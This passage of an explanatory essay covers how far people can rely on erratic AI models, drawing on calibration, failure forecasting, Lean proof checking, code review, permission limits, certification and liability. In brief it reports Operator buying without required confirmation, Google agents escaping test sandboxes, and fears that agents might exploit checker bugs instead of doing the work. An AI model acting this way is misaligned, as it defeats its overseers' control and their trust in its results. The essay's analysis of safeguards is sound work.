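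The guarantee also depends on what the developer counted as correct. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* warns that looser criteria, such as accepting any answer that seems to imply the reference answer, can let incomplete or misleading answers pass. Once the provider updates the model or customers start asking new kinds of questions, the old cases are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

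Selective prediction restores a form of calibration when its conditions hold. Users know how often the answers they receive will be wrong on average, but not how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

### Forecasting success from the task

Voting and abstention scores usually can't be calculated until the model has answered. The Predictable AI research program aims instead to forecast whether a model will succeed before anyone uses it. The most thorough test so far is in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

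GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions by what each one demands, using 18 scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. A question about where someone thinks an object is, after it was moved without their knowledge, might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample of questions. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the language model's success from these ratings and from how hard the answer was to guess.

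In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave separate results for each model. The table shows the discrimination of the forecasts, first averaged over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, and then for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate. The last column is for a different forecaster, included for comparison, which is a language model that the team trained to predict success directly from the text of the question.

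| Questions to forecast | From demands, average | From demands, o1 only | From text, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Someone who knew only a model's average accuracy would give every question the same forecast, with a discrimination of 0.5. The demand ratings improve on this, and they carry over to new material better than the text does. The forecasts were also well calibrated, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

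Still, at a discrimination of 0.75, the forecaster ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. It also did worse on new benchmarks for reasoning models such as o1 than for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection had too few very hard questions. Models have improved greatly since o1, so a forecaster would presumably need harder questions to predict their rarer failures. Harder questions wouldn't help it predict the failures that surprise users most, like the mug-counting one, because it will predict success when it rates a task's demands as low.

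Forecasts of agents' success are also less accurate on unfamiliar work. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses a method from school testing to estimate each agent's ability and each coding task's difficulty, then calculates the chance of success from the two. It made useful predictions for new tasks and new combinations of model and software. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried to estimate difficulty without running an agent, but on unfamiliar kinds of task its estimates had a correlation of only 0.225 with actual difficulty.

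Knowing that a task is hard is also different from knowing that a particular run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster that gives every run of the first task a 10 percent chance of failure, and every run of the second a 90 percent chance, has a discrimination of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its discrimination is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same forecast.

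Developers of software that monitors an agent at work and predicts failure often report discrimination scores of 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.9 percent of the comparisons behind such scores were between different tasks or different agents. When they compared runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, though they did better later. Stopping bad runs early would save computing resources only if discrimination reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

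An agent's own confidence also predicts which tasks it will fail better than which attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model on simulated household tasks. Over whole runs, the model's confidence separated successes from failures with a discrimination score of 0.74 to 0.88 between tasks, but only about 0.65 between runs of one task.

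With a perfect forecast of difficulty, a user of model A would know exactly which tasks to avoid. For model B, the same forecast would be a 90 percent chance of success on every task, because the errors depend on random draws that haven't happened yet.

### Many cases and one case

This kind of forecast is more useful to a company than to its customers. Suppose a company gives 10,000 answers a year, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. It can expect about 500 errors, and the total will nearly always fall between 450 and 550, so it can set aside money for compensation. A customer who receives one answer can't use that predictable total to tell whether the answer is right.

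The total number of errors is steady only because the errors are independent. If 1,000 customers ask the same yes-or-no question and the model is right 40 percent of the time, about 600 of them get a wrong answer. If each customer instead receives the majority answer from a large enough number of attempts, nearly all 1,000 get a wrong answer. A company that uses voting may therefore have fewer errors in most years and occasionally a very large number at once.

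An average can justify relying on a single answer. If nothing distinguishes a customer's case from the others, an accuracy of 95 percent is a good reason for that customer to be 95 percent confident. Similarly, in Bahuguna's results, voting made a right answer less likely on most questions but more likely overall, so someone who didn't know which kind of question they had would still have been better off with the vote.

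The average is a poor guide when the customer knows something relevant that it doesn't reflect, such as having income in two countries. It can also be accurate but too low for the customer's stakes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 each to the company and the customer, while a wrong one costs the company 10 in compensation and complaints and costs the customer 100 in penalties that the compensation doesn't cover. At 95 percent accuracy, the company gains an average of 0.45 per answer and the customer loses 4.05. The company profits at any accuracy above 91 percent, but the customer would need more than 99 percent to rely on the answer without checking it.

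## Reliance based on checking, limited stakes and responsible organisations

The customer in this example needs more from the model than 99 percent accuracy because they act on its answer without checking it and bear most of the loss if it is wrong. If either condition changes, relying on the model may become reasonable even though its answers are as erratic as before.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

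Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. The check works equally well whether the numbers came from a mathematician or a random-number generator. Other answers take as much work to check as to find. To check a model's count of the mugs in a photograph, a user has to count them, which makes the model's count unnecessary.

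Mathematical proofs are usually easier to check than to find. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and 27 percent as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried.

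Solving 6 percent of a large set of open problems is extraordinary for mathematicians who can discard the failures, but a mathematician who needed one particular problem solved by a deadline could not have counted on a model with that record. Checking can justify relying on an answer the user already has, but not expecting the model to provide one.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the 722 manuscripts, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day.

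The three withdrawals also show how errors spread when results depend on each other. One of the most important papers in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, that proof depended on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. A reader who checked only the 62 pages of the main paper would have missed any error in either result.

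### What a proof checker guarantees

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, says the company was also publishing many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

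A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one. A sign error like the one OpenAI found would normally make the program reject the step that depended on it. The method also catches errors that human referees miss. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof of that theorem runs to tens of thousands of pages.

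Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The code leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the coded statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

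A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition. The theorem would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof that did not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper claims. The release includes Lean code for 290 results, and Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it did.

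How much people still have to read varies widely. One result in the release states that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts have checked. Axiom's statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

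According to the same post, the best evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If an error had left a real group out of the list, the classification would be false and Lean would have rejected the proof. This reasoning works for errors that make a theorem false, but not for definitions so broad that they make the theorem easier to prove.

Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result was 13 million lines long, and a writer who tried to compile it ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the writer temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few readers have such a machine, so most rely on someone else's report that the proof passed.

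### Human review as a bottleneck

Most work has no proof checker, so a person has to read the output, and models can produce it faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. After about nine months with the tools, developers were submitting twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes). The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and each developer was changing about 2.2 times as much code per month.

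The developers' working time rose much less, from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month. If they also reviewed one another's code, they had far more to read in only slightly more time. The share of changes that the company later reverted didn't rise, which is encouraging. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure could also miss errors that careless reviewers overlooked.

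Open-source projects publish their review records, which allow a more direct comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations and measured the share of pull requests that a person other than the author had formally reviewed. The share was about 80 percent for pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally instead of each pull request, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

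The review rate for contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30 percent. These contributors already received less review than others in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, when their rate was about 50 percent. Even so, human review is less common in the record where there is more evidence of automation.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. With human-only changes, projects usually do the reverse, presumably because newcomers know less about the code. The absence of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody checked, since a pull request may have passed automated tests or its author may have read it carefully.

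The errors missed in a hurried review can outweigh the time it seems to save. If a team makes 100 changes a month, 10 of which contain an error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, two get through. If AI doubles the number of changes to 200 with the same error rate, and rushed reviewers catch only half of the 20 errors, 10 get through.

The tax adviser's calculation assumed a perfect check. If a reviewer catches only a share q of the errors, the average yield becomes

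p − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c

where p, L and c are the chance of a right answer, the loss from an error and the cost of the check, as before. With the adviser's earlier figures, the yield falls from 0.4 with a perfect reviewer to zero with one who catches 80 percent of the errors. Below that, the adviser would do better without the model. The flight-simulation experiments, in which people noticed only a third of a steady system's failures while busy with other tasks, suggest that 80 percent is not a safe assumption.

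### Limiting what an error can do

An erratic model can be acceptable as an assistant where it would be unacceptable acting alone, because a person can catch its errors while they are still only bad drafts. This depends on the person having a real chance to stop each failure before it does harm. Someone who approves 500 drafts an hour provides almost no supervision.

Engineers can also let the agent act alone but limit the damage it can do. They can make its actions reversible, for example by keeping backups or holding each payment for a day before sending it, or they can give the agent narrow permissions. The table applies both measures to a model that is right 90 percent of the time, gains 1 from each success and normally loses 20 from each error.

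| Arrangement | Average yield per task |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone and its errors are permanent | −1.1 |
| A person reviews everything at a cost of 0.5 and catches every error | 0.40 |
| The agent acts alone, and errors cost 1 to undo, but people notice one in five too late | 0.42 |
| The agent acts alone, but only on the 80 percent of tasks where an error costs no more than 3 | 0.48 |

The figures are invented, and small changes to them would alter the order. But they show that limiting an agent's actions can help as much as reviewing them, even if the model doesn't improve. They also show the drawback of narrow permissions, since the agent in the last row leaves a fifth of the work undone.

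Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error in time. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup within hours, but it may not discover for a year that an agent has been assigning expenses to the wrong account. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as sending a customer's medical records to a stranger.

Small losses can also add up. If an agent that may refund up to $50 at a time misreads a new policy and makes 10,000 mistaken refunds, the company loses up to $500,000. A limit on each refund is enough only if errors are rare and scattered. A limit of $1,000 on total daily refunds would cap each day's loss even if every decision were wrong in the same way.

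Permissions are also easier to test than the model's behaviour when the feared error is very rare. An engineer who relied on testing alone would need about 3 million sessions without a deletion to be 95 percent confident that an agent deletes a database in fewer than one session in a million. An engineer who removes the agent's permission to delete only has to confirm that the database rejects the command, whatever the model outputs.

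The limit has to be outside the model. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation. If the agent decides when to ask for confirmation, that safeguard is as erratic as the agent. A payment system that refuses every purchase without a code from the user is much safer. Boundaries outside the model can also fail. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google testified at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that its agents had escaped test environments three times and reached the live internet.

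Rabanser and colleagues measure safety as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent would look good in an average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that a gain in consistency can't offset a decline in safety.

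### Certification, incident reports and liability

Airline passengers can't check a plane's software or limit what it does, so they rely on organizations that can. Rabanser and colleagues point out that certification in fields such as aviation and nuclear power requires systems to behave consistently, fail within limits and degrade predictably under stress. American aviation regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and they aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

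A language model on a typical hosted service would fail the requirement for determinism. Making its output repeatable would satisfy the rule but not its purpose. A regulator could more usefully certify the whole system, including the permissions, the checks and the person who can stop it. For example, it could establish that the system can't move more than $1,000 whatever the model answers, even if it could not predict the answer.

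The New York City Council has considered a bill that would ban deploying an AI model without third-party certification. Voss writes that the certification would cover task performance, unequal effects on different groups, data privacy and safety. Its usefulness to a customer would depend on how the certifier tests performance. A test of average accuracy alone would give models A and B the same mark. A certificate also applies only to the version tested, so it loses value when the provider changes the model.

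Incident reports describe what went wrong after release. OpenAI keeps a public record of withdrawals and revisions to its mathematics papers, so mathematicians can check a paper's status before building on it. Incident reports are most useful for systematic errors, because every office doing the same task can learn from one office's failure. A report of a random error can at least show how much damage is possible.

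Liability determines who pays for a chatbot's mistake. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

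Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the suggestion remarkable. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the site was right and another wrong. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

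The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on that. A company with an erratic chatbot on its website would be in the same position as one whose chatbot was always wrong. The passenger had kept a screenshot, which matters even more when a chatbot is erratic. If the company later asks the same question and gets the correct answer, a customer without a record may be unable to show that the chatbot gave a wrong one.

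Liability can also change what a company is willing to offer. If the company in the earlier example had to pay the customer's loss of 100 as well as its own 10, the accuracy it needed to avoid losing money would rise from about 91 percent to 99.1 percent, close to what the customer needed.

Few customers would recover the full amount, because many won't notice the error and others won't bring a claim over a few hundred dollars. The tribunal mostly hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Compensation is also a poor substitute for a correct answer when an error harms someone's health. Liability therefore works best when an error is easy to prove and money can repair the harm.

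### Process and purpose when performance is erratic

Lee and See identify three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. If a model performs erratically, perhaps users can still rely on it because they understand its process or approve of its designers' purpose.

Understanding how a language model picks tokens can explain why it answers a tax question differently on two runs, but not which answer is right. Understanding the process around the model can be far more useful. A mathematician who knows that a program publishes only proofs Lean has accepted has good reason to rely on them, even without knowing how the model found them. Similarly, a manager can understand a rule that blocks an agent's deletions without understanding the agent.

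The designers' purpose supports a narrower set of expectations. If a company wants its chatbot to give impartial advice and has tested it for bias, customers have some reason to expect that its errors won't systematically favor an advertiser and that the company will tell them about important changes. But random sampling can still produce a wrong figure, even when the company has good intentions. And because companies build general-purpose models for no particular task, the designers' purpose is little evidence of whether a model is suitable for a specific one.

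Lee and See expect trust based on motives to be less fragile than trust based only on performance. Even if they are right, that durability may be bad for users. A customer who forgives a chatbot's mistakes because the company seems well-meaning will go on trusting the chatbot after the evidence shows that it is unreliable.

### Whether control replaces trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would say that much of this reliance is not trust. They point out that people can cooperate without trusting each other if some outside control protects them. An employee may work with a colleague they distrust because they know a manager would punish any betrayal. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Someone who accepts a proof because Lean has checked it, or who lets an agent write only drafts, has avoided being vulnerable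 to the model.

The objection is right about the model, but the comparison with the colleague is imperfect. Punishment deters a person who can foresee it and choose to behave differently, so a fine can't deter a model from producing a bad output by chance. It can give a company reason to test more carefully or to keep the agent away from the database. External control therefore works through the company's decisions and through physical or technical limits on the model.

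Users may not need to trust the model at all. A bookkeeper wants correct accounts, and relying on the model is warranted if checks and limits give good evidence that the accounts will be correct. The bookkeeper's attitude towards the model doesn't affect the result. This argument works wherever checking is easy enough. But people often delegate a task because they don't have time to supervise it, and a capable model is much less useful to someone who must check everything than to someone who can safely leave it alone.

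A deeper difficulty is that people must trust the checks themselves. Lean accepts a proof if a small program called the kernel accepts every step. In August 2026 Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two postmortems on bugs in the kernel, after AI agents had become very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has been proved consistent, which roughly means it won't accept a proof of a contradiction.

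That proof also had to be checked, and the official Lean kernel did this. The proof assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against such bugs, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, though every one of these checks still requires some trust.

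Adding a checker is worthwhile if it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the others. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a million. If half of each checker's failures come from a flaw they share, both will accept about one in 2,000, so the second checker only halves the number of bad proofs accepted. This is why it helps to have kernels written separately in different languages, and reviewers who didn't help write the code.

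A proof checker also has the predictability that the model lacks. It gives the same result each time it checks the same proof, so once someone finds a bug, others can reproduce it, fix it and recheck old proofs. Human reviewers are less consistent, and a tired one may approve work they would otherwise reject. Trusting a reviewer instead of the model is better only if the reviewer catches enough of the model's errors.

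One drawback of a predictable checker is that a flaw that can be exploited once can be exploited every time. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people feared AI agents would look for a bug in Lean instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, had not seen an agent do this unless told to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians still rushed to check it with con-leche. A random error is unlikely to land on a rare flaw in the checker, but a system that keeps trying until its output passes may find one. A check that is good enough for honest mistakes may therefore be too weak for such a system.
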